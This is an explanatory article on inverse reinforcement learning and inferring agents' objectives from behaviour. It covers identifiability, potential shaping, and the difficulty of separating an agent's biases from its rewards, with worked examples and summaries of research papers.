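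Economists mostly use the estimated rewards to predict what people would do under a new tax or price, so they need the rewards to be right. Computer scientists more often use them to train a machine, and may only need the machine to behave well. Computer scientists have also worked at a much larger scale. Rawat and Rust describe a model of route preferences for Google Maps with 360 million adjustable parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

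### Do people infer goals this way?

People constantly infer what others want from their actions, and psychologists have tested whether these judgements resemble Bayesian inference. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum (2009) call the idea inverse planning. An observer imagines how an agent would plan for each possible goal, then asks which plan best matches what the agent did. The researchers showed people animations of a figure moving around walls in a space with three marked objects. They stopped the animation at various points and asked people to rate how likely each object was to be the figure's goal.

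The researchers calculated the same probabilities for a Boltzmann-rational planner. In the first experiment, a model in which the figure could change its goal along the way made predictions that correlated above 0.9 with people's ratings. It did better than a model with one fixed goal, which gave too much weight to movements the figure had made before changing direction.

In *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2011) tested in more detail what people infer from single choices. They gave 43 students 47 cards, each showing which bag of sweets somebody had picked from the bags on offer. Every chosen bag contained a particular sweet, x, and the students sorted the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked x. Someone who takes x alone over a bag of four other sweets probably likes x a lot, whereas someone who takes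 a bag of x and three others over a bag with one sweet may just want more sweets.

A model that inverted the Boltzmann rule with Bayes' theorem placed the cards an average of 2.3 positions from where the students did. Jern and colleagues also tried parts of the calculation on their own. Ranking the cards by how surprising each choice was gave an average error of 7.0, because a surprising choice can provide no evidence about x, as when every bag contains x. Ranking them by how likely the choice would be if x were the person's favourite gave an error of 17.8, because this ignored other reasons for the choice, such as there being only one bag.

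The students might instead have relied on simple cues, such as the number of sweets the person turned down. For most students, a cue-based model needed at least four cues to match the Bayesian model's accuracy, and for 14 students even a weighted sum of all ten cues was less accurate.

The results were less uniform when Jern and colleagues replaced the sweets with electric shocks and asked which shock the person seemed to find most tolerable. After excluding three outliers from 42 students, they found that 20 of the remaining 39 belonged to groups best fitted by one of two Bayesian models. Combinations of cues fitted nine others better, and ten fell into no clear group. In 2017 the same researchers reported further experiments in which people compared pairs of choices, and inverse decision-making again predicted their judgements well.

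These experiments support the claim that observers often judge as if they were inverting a model of choice, though they may reach their answers by a method that takes less computation. Jern and colleagues suggest that people might imagine a few possible sets of preferences and check which would have led to the choice.

### What the methods assume

Every one of these methods turns behaviour into an objective with the help of assumptions that the behaviour itself does not supply.

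| Method | Environment | Reward | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear constraints | Known chances of moving between states | One number per state, or a weighted sum of features | Always takes a best action |
| Feature matching | Known well enough to compute the best policy for any weights | Weighted sum of listed features | Good enough to be worth matching |
| Maximum entropy | Known, with chance having little effect on behaviour | Weighted sum of listed features | Boltzmann-rational over whole paths |
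| Bayesian inference | Known | Any function to which the prior gives some probability | Boltzmann-rational at each step, with a given β |
| Dynamic discrete choice | Estimated from data | A formula with a few unknowns, or a known reward for one action in each state | Takes the best action, given rewards the observer cannot see |

The table describes the basic versions, and researchers have since relaxed many of their assumptions. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues extended maximum entropy to environments where chance plays a large part, and later methods use neural networks to learn the features. Some recent methods work from recorded moves between states, without a model of the environment. Rawat and Rust point out that even these methods assume that the agent's beliefs about the environment are correct.

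An observer can reverse this last assumption if the reward is already known. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed the server's reward was winning the game. The researchers could then estimate how likely servers thought they were to win with each direction of serve.

When both the agent's beliefs and its reward are uncertain, the reward function can wrongly account for behaviour caused by something the rest of the model leaves out. Tran and colleagues give the example of a parent who drives around a toll road on the way to school and work. The parent may dislike paying, have to meet a school deadline, lack access to a suitable vehicle or not know about the road. The road may have been congested, or a gap in the GPS record may only make it look as though the parent avoided it. A sufficiently flexible reward function could fit the recorded route in all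 six cases by assigning the toll road a low reward. Tran and colleagues therefore recommend representing closed roads, deadlines and recording errors separately, so that the algorithm does not mistake them for the driver's preferences.

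## Why does the same behaviour fit many objectives?

The parent who avoided the toll road was hard to interpret because the observer knew too little about the circumstances. Knowing more would help, but many reward functions would still fit an agent's behaviour even if the agent chose well, the observer had an exact model of its environment, and the record of its behaviour never ended. An objective is identifiable only if no other objective would produce the same observations, and a single environment almost never provides enough evidence to rule out the others.

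### Zero rewards, units and unvisited places

One rival objective is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, as it did for the mouse in the corridor. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no series of experiments can therefore exclude it if the agent always takes a best action. It is easier to exclude for a Boltzmann-rational agent, which would choose every option with equal probability if the reward were zero everywhere.

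The units of reward are arbitrary too. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices, in any environment, as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh treat these as two ways of writing the same reward function, so it doesn't matter that an observer can't tell them apart. The scale does affect a Boltzmann-rational agent's choices but, as before, an observer can't separate it from β.

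An agent that always takes a best action may also leave much of its environment unvisited. If it always walks past a side room, the room may be empty, or it may hold something good that doesn't make up for the penalty for entering. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that the rewards inside such a room can be almost anything, as long as the reward for entering is low enough to keep the agent out. A Boltzmann-rational agent tries every action sooner or later, so with unlimited data only the places it cannot reach remain unknown.

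### Potential shaping

Another source of ambiguity is much less obvious. It comes from work on training. People who train learning programs often add rewards for progress, and a careless addition can change what is best to do. A robot that earns a bonus for each step towards its goal, and loses nothing for steps back, may do best by going to and fro. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one kind of addition is always safe. The trainer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this amount whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

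γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains the discounted potential of a state on arriving and loses it on leaving, so the additions cancel along any path. As long as any end state has a potential of 0, only −Φ of the starting state remains, which is the same whatever the agent does next. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward can change the best policy unless the trainer knows something more about the environment.

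Suppose an agent at A can push a door to get to B, for a reward of −0.1. From B it can move to an end state for a reward of 1. Waiting in either place earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. If we give B a potential of 5 and the other states 0, the reward for pushing becomes −0.1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.4, the reward for moving to the end state becomes 1 − 5 = −4, and the reward for waiting at B becomes 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. The table also gives each action's value from the Bellman equation.

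| Action | True reward | Shaped reward | Value under true reward | Value under shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push at A | −0.1 | 4.4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Wait at A | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Move on from B | 1 | −4 | 1.00 | −4.00 |
| Wait at B | 0 | −0.5 | 0.90 | −4.10 |

Under both reward functions, pushing beats waiting by 0.08 and moving on beats waiting by 0.1, so the agent behaves the same way whether it always takes the best action or follows the Boltzmann rule. But they describe very different agents. One puts up with a stiff door to collect something on the other side. The other loves pushing the door, hates being at B, and leaves because staying would be slightly worse.

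### What behaviour does determine

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much a policy reveals about the reward behind it. Their agent follows the Boltzmann rule with an entropy bonus, so the logarithm of an action's probability equals β times the difference between that action's value and V(s), the value of being in state s. Combining this with the Bellman equation gives

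r(s, a) = (1/β) × log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × E[V(s′)]

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. Behaviour supplies the first term on the right but not V. Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can choose V freely, and that for every choice the formula gives a reward function that produces exactly the observed policy. The last two terms are a shaping term with −V as the potential. So, for a given environment, discount factor and β, two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if they differ by a shaping term.

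Kang traces the result to a 2002 paper by the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar and stresses that it holds no matter how rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extended the result to environments with infinitely many states and actions.

The door example has four unknown rewards, two at A and two at B. The policy gives only one independent number in each place, because the probabilities of the two actions must add up to 1. That leaves two free numbers, the potentials of A and B. They remain free because a choice only compares actions available in the same situation. When the agent pushes, the observer learns that the immediate and future rewards together favour pushing, but can shift any amount from one to the other without changing the predicted choice.

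A flawless agent reveals even less. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that such an agent shows which action is best but not by how much. The flawless agent would push the door at any penalty below 0.9, so an observer who already knew every other reward could conclude only that the penalty was below 0.9. A Boltzmann-rational agent with a β of 10 pushes 69 per cent of the time if the penalty is 0.1 and 60 per cent if it is 0.5. Irregular choices are therefore more informative here, but only if they follow the Boltzmann rule.

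### The jammed door

While the door works, the same behaviour is optimal under both reward functions. Now suppose the door jams, so that pushing leaves the agent at A. Under the true reward, the agent should wait, since pushing reduces its reward by 0.1 and achieves nothing. Under the shaped reward, it should keep pushing forever, since each push gives a reward of 4.4, for a discounted total of 44.

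This is consistent with Ng and colleagues' proof that shaping is safe in every environment, because the term they add depends on where the agent ends up. When the door is jammed, the agent stays at A, so the added term is 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 and pushing earns −0.1 again. The problem arises from storing a single number for "push at A", because that number includes the potential of B and stays at 4.4 after pushing no longer leads there.

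Storing a separate reward for each outcome doesn't help much. While the door worked, pushing never left the agent at A, so the record is compatible with any reward for that outcome. Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If rewards may depend on where an action leads, then whatever average rewards you choose for the actions whose results have changed, some reward function assigns them and still fits the old environment.

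### Watching the agent in several environments

The jam also helps the observer distinguish between rewards. Pushing and waiting now lead to the same place, so future rewards cancel out and the agent's choices depend only on the immediate rewards. With a β of 10 and a penalty of 0.1 for pushing, the agent pushes about 27 per cent of the time. Under the shaped reward it would push almost every time, so the observer can rule that reward out by briefly watching the agent at the jammed door.

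Cao and colleagues proved that the policies of Boltzmann-rational agents with the same reward function in two environments determine that reward up to an added constant, if the environments differ sufficiently in their transitions or discount factors. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains what "sufficiently" means. The method fails if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward function. For the door, this is possible only with potentials that are equal at A and B, which amounts to adding a constant to the reward at every step, including those after the end.

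Amin and Singh studied how an experimenter should choose the environments in which to observe an agent, assuming that the agent always acts optimally and that its rewards depend only on the state. In one of their mazes, the agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. Either only x is rewarding, or a square y on the way may be rewarding too. The experimenter can distinguish these explanations by moving the walls. In another maze, the agent goes to y, which is 4 steps away, rather than x, which is 11 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.8, and ignoring any rewards collected on the way, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷ times as much as x, or about a fifth.

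An experimenter who could build any environment would need surprisingly few. Amin and Singh's procedure has two stages:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay in its state or switch to the other one in the pair. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent, working on all the states at once.

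The second stage measures rewards in much the same way that the gamble between a mango and a lemon measured the utility of an apple. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 20 experiments would be enough.

Real experimenters can't send a mouse between opposite corners of a maze in a single step, so Amin and Singh suggest choosing each new maze by how much it is certain to shrink the set of rewards that still fit the mouse's behaviour. They tested this on a simulated grid of 100 squares, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest nothing. With only one maze, even the best of the many combinations of maze and settings they tried misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5. Choosing a series of mazes adaptively identified the rewards effectively.

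Observing an agent in more environments helps only if they differ in the right way. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same kinds of squares in different layouts. A reward learned in the first grid works in both, but a reward learned in the second can fail in the first, however much feedback the learner gets. Cao and colleagues warn that if two environments are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the policies can become large errors in the reward. Observers of historical data or wild animals can't choose the environments, so they have to use whatever variation there is.

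### Restricting the reward

An observer with only one environment can instead assume that the reward depends on the state but not the action. Cao and colleagues showed that if all transitions are deterministic, such a reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when chains of linked states connect all the states. Two states are linked if, from some state, one action can lead to the first and another action to the second.

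The condition can fail in ordinary cases. For example, a mouse might live in one cage by day and another by night, with no control over the move. If the discount factor is 0.9, adding 0.9 to every daytime reward and subtracting 1 from every night-time reward doesn't change the mouse's choices. The loss comes one step after the gain, so discounting reduces it to 0.9 and the two cancel.

Even when the condition holds, the assumption may be false. The condition holds in the door example, where exactly one state-only reward, up to an added constant, fits a Boltzmann-rational agent with a known β: −0.1 for each step at A, about −0.11 for each step at B, and 0 at the end. This reward reproduces the 0.08 and 0.1 differences perfectly, but it represents the agent as trying to get away from A and B and leaves out the penalty for pushing. With this reward, the agent would be indifferent between pushing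 and waiting at a jammed door, but the actual agent prefers to wait.

Economists more often fix the reward of one action in each state. If we know that waiting earns 0 at both A and B, both potentials must be 0 and we recover the true rewards exactly. Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction, since for any behaviour the model allows, some reward function that meets the assumption fits it. That is true for the observed environment, but the assumption can affect predictions in a new one. If the agent really loved pushing and lost 0.5 by waiting at B, we would still recover the ordinary rewards and wrongly predict that the agent would wait at a jammed door.

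### Reporting every reward that fits

A more cautious observer can report the whole set of reward functions that fit. For an agent that always takes a best action, Ng and Russell's linear constraints describe this set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several imperfect agents with the same objective. The observer states how far each agent may fall short of the best possible total reward, finds the reward functions compatible with each agent, and keeps those compatible with all of them. Adding an agent never enlarges the set, and is sure to shrink it if the new agent spends enough of its time on actions that none of the others tried and comes close enough to the best total reward.

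An observer who keeps the whole set of rewards can check whether a conclusion depends on an arbitrary choice among them. Every Boltzmann-rational explanation of the door-pushing predicts the same behaviour while the door works, but their predictions differ for when it jams, so the observer knows not to make a forecast for that case. But the set may be too large to be useful. Kim and colleagues note that it still contains a constant reward, which standard software may well return, so they add conditions to avoid it. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) picks a reward at the centre of the set. This is a sensible way to avoid extremes, but the centre is no more likely to be the true reward than any other point unless the observer has a reason to think so.

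Real records are finite, which adds sampling error. *Reward Centroids* calculates how many trajectories (complete runs of behaviour) an observer needs in order to see every state the agent ever visits. The number depends mostly on how often the rarest state appears. If the agent visits 20 states and the rarest appears in one run in a hundred, about 600 runs give a 95 per cent chance of seeing them all.

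Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour studied rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They proved that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories, and that in the simplest setting no method can do substantially better. The gap between the learned policy's fit to the agent's behaviour and the best available fit shrinks at the same rate. Earlier guarantees for this kind of gap shrank only with 1/√n, so halving it took four times as much data rather than twice as much. However, their measure of error gives little weight to reward differences that barely affect behaviour, and none to those that don't affect it at all, so the faster rate doesn't help resolve the ambiguity from shaping.

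### Which uses tolerate the ambiguity?

According to Skalse and colleagues, the ambiguity does not matter for a given use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. This is true of predicting what the agent will do in the same environment, and of training a machine to do the same job there. For example, someone who wants a robot to get through a working door can use either the true reward or the shaped one.

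Both reward functions also give the same forecasts about some changed conditions. Suppose pushing now carries an extra penalty of 1, and the door still works. Pushing is then worth −0.2 under both reward functions, so both predict that the agent will stop. The penalty changes the reward by a known amount, and the shaping term still cancels because every action leads to the same state as before. For the same reason, economists' forecasts about car taxes are more reliable to the extent that a tax changes the price of a purchase but not what happens afterwards. Economists still need to know the scale of the rewards to tell how much a given sum of money matters to the buyer.

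Acting on the agent's behalf in a new environment fails the test. A helper that had learned the shaped reward would push at the jammed door for ever, and the agent would lose a discounted total of 1 while the helper calculated a gain of 44. Forecasting how the agent would behave there fails in the same way. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when government policy does, so economists can't rely on rules estimated under the old policy. Knowing people's actual rewards would solve the problem, but one environment does not fully reveal them. Tran and colleagues similarly conclude that a reward that reproduces drivers' present routes may not credibly forecast what they will do when a road closes, and that researchers have so far done little to test whether rewards learned on one road network work on another.

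## What if the agent makes systematic mistakes?

A person sets out for a vegetarian café but stops to eat at a doughnut shop on the way. Someone who wanted doughnuts from the start would have gone to a closer branch of the same shop, and someone set on the café would have walked past. An observer who assumes that people choose well apart from random slips has to attribute part of the trip to chance.

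*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) used this case to show what a model of temptation adds. Its agents discount hyperbolically, so a reward d steps away counts for 1 / (1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 6 and the café meal 10. When the person sets out, the doughnut shop is 3 steps away and the café 5.

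| | Doughnut | Café meal |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 6 / 4 = 1.50 | 10 / 6 = 1.67 |
| Value at the shop door | 6 / 1 = 6.00 | 10 / 3 = 3.33 |

A person sets out preferring a meal at the café but, at the door of the doughnut shop, prefers a doughnut. A constant discount factor can't produce this reversal, because the café meal always comes two steps after the doughnut and their relative value would stay the same. Evans and colleagues call an agent naive if it doesn't foresee the reversal. A sophisticated agent does foresee it, and may take a longer route to the café to avoid passing the shop.

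The researchers then considered three trips by one person, who ate at the doughnut shop twice and took the long route to eat at the café once. An observer who doesn't account for temptation would conclude that the person prefers doughnuts and that the café trip was noise. Evans and colleagues' model, which uses Bayes' theorem to estimate preferences and biases together, gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54 per cent also thought the person preferred the café. That result is hard to distinguish from an even split, but it shows that people don't simply count choices.

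When 120 people knew that the person was well informed and had chosen the café before, they rated temptation as the best explanation of the doughnut trip. Without that background, people more often suggested that the person didn't know about the nearer branch or liked the second one better. The model also ranked temptation lower without the background, because temptation explains the trip only within a narrow range of preferences. The person has to prefer the café, but not so strongly that they would have resisted the doughnuts.

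An observer with the wrong model of an agent's mistakes can do worse than one with no model of them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an observer who assumes the mistake was a weakness for short-term pleasures might infer that the student enjoys writing all night.

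### Planner and reward

Can an observer work out the mistakes from the behaviour as well? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this is impossible without further assumptions. They treat behaviour as the output of a planner, which contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and limits, applied to a reward function:

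p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the agent's policy π for every situation and wants to find the planner p and the reward function R. Their first result is that for any reward function and any policy, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The proof is to choose a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. The doughnut-eater could therefore have any objective, including avoiding food.

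Watching the agent in more environments can remove much of the ambiguity that potential shaping causes, but not this kind, because a planner that ignores the reward can reproduce the agent's behaviour in all of them. This ambiguity also leaves a helper with no safe course of action. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that whatever the helper does, some reward function makes the resulting loss at least half the largest possible loss.

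Most of these pairs of planner and reward are absurd, but absurdity is hard to define. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy:

| Planner | Reward function | The doughnut-eater on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what the agent does, 0 for anything else | Wanted to do exactly this, and made no mistakes |
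| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what the agent does, 0 for anything else | Hates every step and always picks the worst one |

The second pair uses the trivial reward function from earlier. There is also a fourth rival, which is more dangerous because it looks like a serious theory. For any planner p, define a reversed planner −p that does with each reward function what p does with its negative. Then

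−p(−R) = p(R)

so reversing both planner and reward leaves the behaviour unchanged. If the sensible account is that the person wants the café meal and occasionally gives in to doughnuts, the reversed account is that the person wants to avoid the café meal and is usually terrible at avoiding it. A helper that believed this would try to keep the person out of the café.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

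Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits. A preference for short descriptions did defeat the trivial reward function earlier, when "it wants cheese" was much shorter than a list of everything a mouse does. But in that case the observer had already assumed that the mouse usually takes the best action. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the same preference fails when the planner is unknown too. They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has four steps:

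1. Given any pair that fits, one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", produces the policy. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
2. Given the policy, a few short instructions produce each degenerate pair, so these pairs are about as short as any pair can be.
3. Two changes of sign turn the sensible pair into its reversal, so these two are about equally long.
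4. The sensible pair also contains information about which actions are mistakes. The policy doesn't contain that information, so the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones.

The trivial reward function no longer has to be a long list, because a program can define it as "1 for doing what a cheese-seeker would do". We can build a degenerate pair from any short description that a sensible theory provides. Suppose the shortest program for someone's policy is 10,000 bits long, and a degenerate pair adds 50 bits to that while the sensible pair adds 500. If each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability, the degenerate pair is 2⁴⁵⁰ times as probable as the sensible one. No observation can change that ratio, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

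The first result, that any reward fits any policy, is clearly true but not very surprising. The argument about simplicity depends on the language the programs are written in. Someone could design a language in which the symbol "0" stands for the sensible pair, making that pair the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages in which operations such as finding a maximum or changing a sign take little code, as they do in ordinary programming languages. This restriction seems fair, because anyone who designs a language to favour the sensible pair must already know which pair is sensible.

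A better objection is that two pairs can be "about equally long" and still differ greatly in probability. If the sensible pair were 20 bits shorter than its reversal, it would be about a million times as probable. In a review published alongside the paper by the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018), one reviewer complained that the paper put no upper limit on such differences. That is a real gap, but it doesn't show that simplicity works as a method, since we have no reason to expect such a difference to favour the right pair.

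The claim in step 4 is a conjecture, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it one. They support it with three main considerations:

- A sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the policy already contains these facts about behaviour, so this shows that the sensible pair is complex, not that it is more complex than the policy.
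- People disagree about what is rational. They differ between cultures and within them, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Picking one standard therefore takes extra information. This is the best of the three reasons, although choosing among a thousand standards takes only ten bits. The extra length becomes large only if many separate judgements are needed.
- Philosophers and economists have searched for a simple rule for telling preferences from mistakes and have not found one. That is weak evidence that none exists.

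The same reviewer objected that the submitted draft assumed the sensible pair's complexity without justifying it, but found the reply convincing and raised the paper's score. Another reviewer complained that the paper had no human data and said existing methods work well enough despite the ambiguity. Human data couldn't affect the proofs, but they might support or weaken the conjecture. Existing methods may well be good enough for copying a skilled driver, but a helper that copies the doughnut-eater will also stop for doughnuts.

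Even if the conjecture is false, the first three steps imply that the sensible pair can be simpler than its rivals only by a limited margin, so simplicity alone doesn't guarantee finding it. Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the degenerate pairs. Penalising only complex rewards favours the planner that ignores the reward, and penalising only complex planners favours the trivial reward function. Even if we required the planner and reward to be about equally complex, a hybrid could meet that requirement by using one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest.

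### Unlimited data

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, reached a similar conclusion in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He considers an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete record of what a person would do in every situation. He calls working out what the person wants under these conditions the easy version of the problem, and argues that nobody knows how to solve even that. More data helps a model predict what the person does, including their mistakes. To find a better policy than the person's own, the observer must decide which actions are mistakes, and more accurate predictions don't identify them.

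Two accounts of a person that predict the same behaviour can recommend very different kinds of help. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* accepts that in physics, theories with identical predictions are equally good. An engineer could use a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts, because all the calculations come out the same. For people, a commenter on the post gives the example of someone who drinks a lot of coffee because they can't wake up without it, but would rather drink less. An observer who treats the coffee as a mistake will help them cut down. Another observer might notice that people who try heroin go on to seek it, and conclude that everyone wants heroin and that not trying it is the mistake. With a suitable planner, this theory fits people's behaviour just as well.

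### Where could the missing assumptions come from?

Armstrong and Mindermann say that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. They compare this to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. Since people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, they must already share such assumptions.

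The agent's own statements are evidence of its objective only if the observer assumes that people are usually sincere and know what they want. The doughnut-eater might say, "I wish I had kept walking," but speaking is also behaviour, and a planner that ignores the reward can produce that sentence too. Assuming sincerity and self-knowledge is often reasonable, though Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

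Another possibility is to rely on shared human judgements about what counts as an error. Evans and colleagues in effect did this when they checked their model against people's inferences. These judgements work best in simple, familiar cases such as the doughnut shop. They give less guidance where people disagree, and even a widely shared judgement may be biased.

An observer could also look at how the agent works inside. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand that only one unlikely holding could beat. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want to win the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. Two programs would make her call:

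- The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half.
- The second estimates her chance of winning from Bob's confidence and calls if it is below one half.

Both programs produce the same action here, but the first is trying to win and the second is trying to lose. Reading Alice's program would show which she is trying to do, if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning. For a human brain, someone would have to establish what each pattern of activity represents. An agent's inner workings therefore give the observer new evidence, but interpreting it still requires assumptions.

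### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested how much an algorithm could learn with only a few such assumptions. They simulated agents in 14-by-14 mazes, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, while others discounted hyperbolically, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk that a move would go wrong. They ran each kind with and without Boltzmann noise in its choices. They modeled the planner with a neural network, which learned to map a maze and its rewards to the agent's policy.

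The researchers assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar mazes. This assumption doesn't exclude the reversed pair, so they added one of two others. In one method, they gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 mazes so it could learn the planner before inferring the rewards in 1,000 others. In the other, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together, without giving it the true rewards for any maze.

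They scored each method by how much of the maximum reward an agent would collect if it planned perfectly using the inferred rewards:

| Planner used to infer the rewards | Agents without noise | Agents with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network imitating a perfect planner | 87% | 47% |
| Network imitating a Boltzmann-rational planner | 75% | 85% |
| Network trained on mazes with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
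| Network adjusted from a perfect planner | 87% | 86% |
| Network adjusted from a random start | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation, with no network | 96% | 48% |

Learning the agents' biases worked better on average than having the network imitate a fixed planner. Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the networks' inaccuracy outweighs this benefit, because an exact calculation did better even when it ignored the biases. Their results support this conclusion only for agents without noise. With noise, the exact calculation scored about half as much as the network trained on known rewards. The mazes were also an easy test, since an observer who had only located the best square could collect most of the reward.

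When the researchers moved the walls, the network that began from a random start predicted 72 per cent of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the network that had first learned to plan perfectly. Yet the rewards inferred by the randomly started network were almost useless. It had found a combination of planner and reward that predicted behaviour well, but nothing in its training favoured the right one.

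### How much can a small error matter?

Any model of a real person's mistakes will be slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are harmless. An observer who assumes that the agent always takes a best action has no guarantee of inferring a suitable reward function if the agent deviates from this in any way. An observer who uses the Boltzmann rule will still infer a reward function whose best policies are correct, as long as the agent takes the best actions more often than any others. Someone who usually gives in at the doughnut shop doesn't meet that condition. If the reward function must rank all policies correctly, including the poor ones, the only harmless error is a wrong value of β.

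Errors about the discount factor matter. Suppose a mouse can run straight to water for a reward of 1, or go through a side chamber, earning 0 on entering and 1 on reaching the water a step later. The mouse's discount factor is 0.90, so the direct route is worth 1 and the chamber route 0.90, and it runs straight to the water. A second reward function adds 910 for entering the chamber and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it.

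| Value of the chamber route | True reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.91 (the observer's guess) | 0.91 | 910 + 0.91 × (−999) = 0.91 |
| Discount factor 0.90 (the mouse's) | 0.90 | 910 + 0.90 × (−999) = 10.9 |

With a discount factor of 0.91, the additions cancel, as in potential shaping, so an observer who assumes that discount factor can't tell the two reward functions apart. With the mouse's actual discount factor, the altered reward function makes the chamber route look more than ten times as good as the direct route.

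*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. Skalse and Abate proved that if the discount factor is even slightly wrong, the standard methods can't guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one, and almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. In 2022 they had expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct reward function.

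The same result holds for errors about the environment. Suppose an observer wrongly believes that a floor is slippery, so that a mouse stepping right is equally likely to land directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Under this belief, a reward of 1 for every landing has the same average, 1, as a reward of −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal, so the observer can't distinguish them. But on the actual floor the mouse always lands directly to the right, and gets 1 under the first and −1 under the second.

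These are worst cases. A method that favours small rewards would never choose the reward function with values of 910 and −1,000. Skalse and Abate also acknowledge that limiting the possible reward functions could avoid some of the problems, if the true one is still among them. Their theorems rule out a guarantee that small errors will do little damage, but they don't show that small errors usually do much.

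### Making use of imperfect agents

Mistakes can even help an observer who knows what form they take. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone near a dangerous hole with different rewards beyond it. A rational person keeps away whatever the rewards are, and so reveals nothing about them. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which reward is larger.

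Difficult decisions can be similarly informative. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts. A doctor who starts treatment once the chance of illness exceeds 20 per cent must regard a missed illness as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. If every case were obvious, an observer couldn't infer this threshold. The paper proves that an observer can identify a person's exact preferences from uncertain decisions, even when the person doesn't decide optimally.

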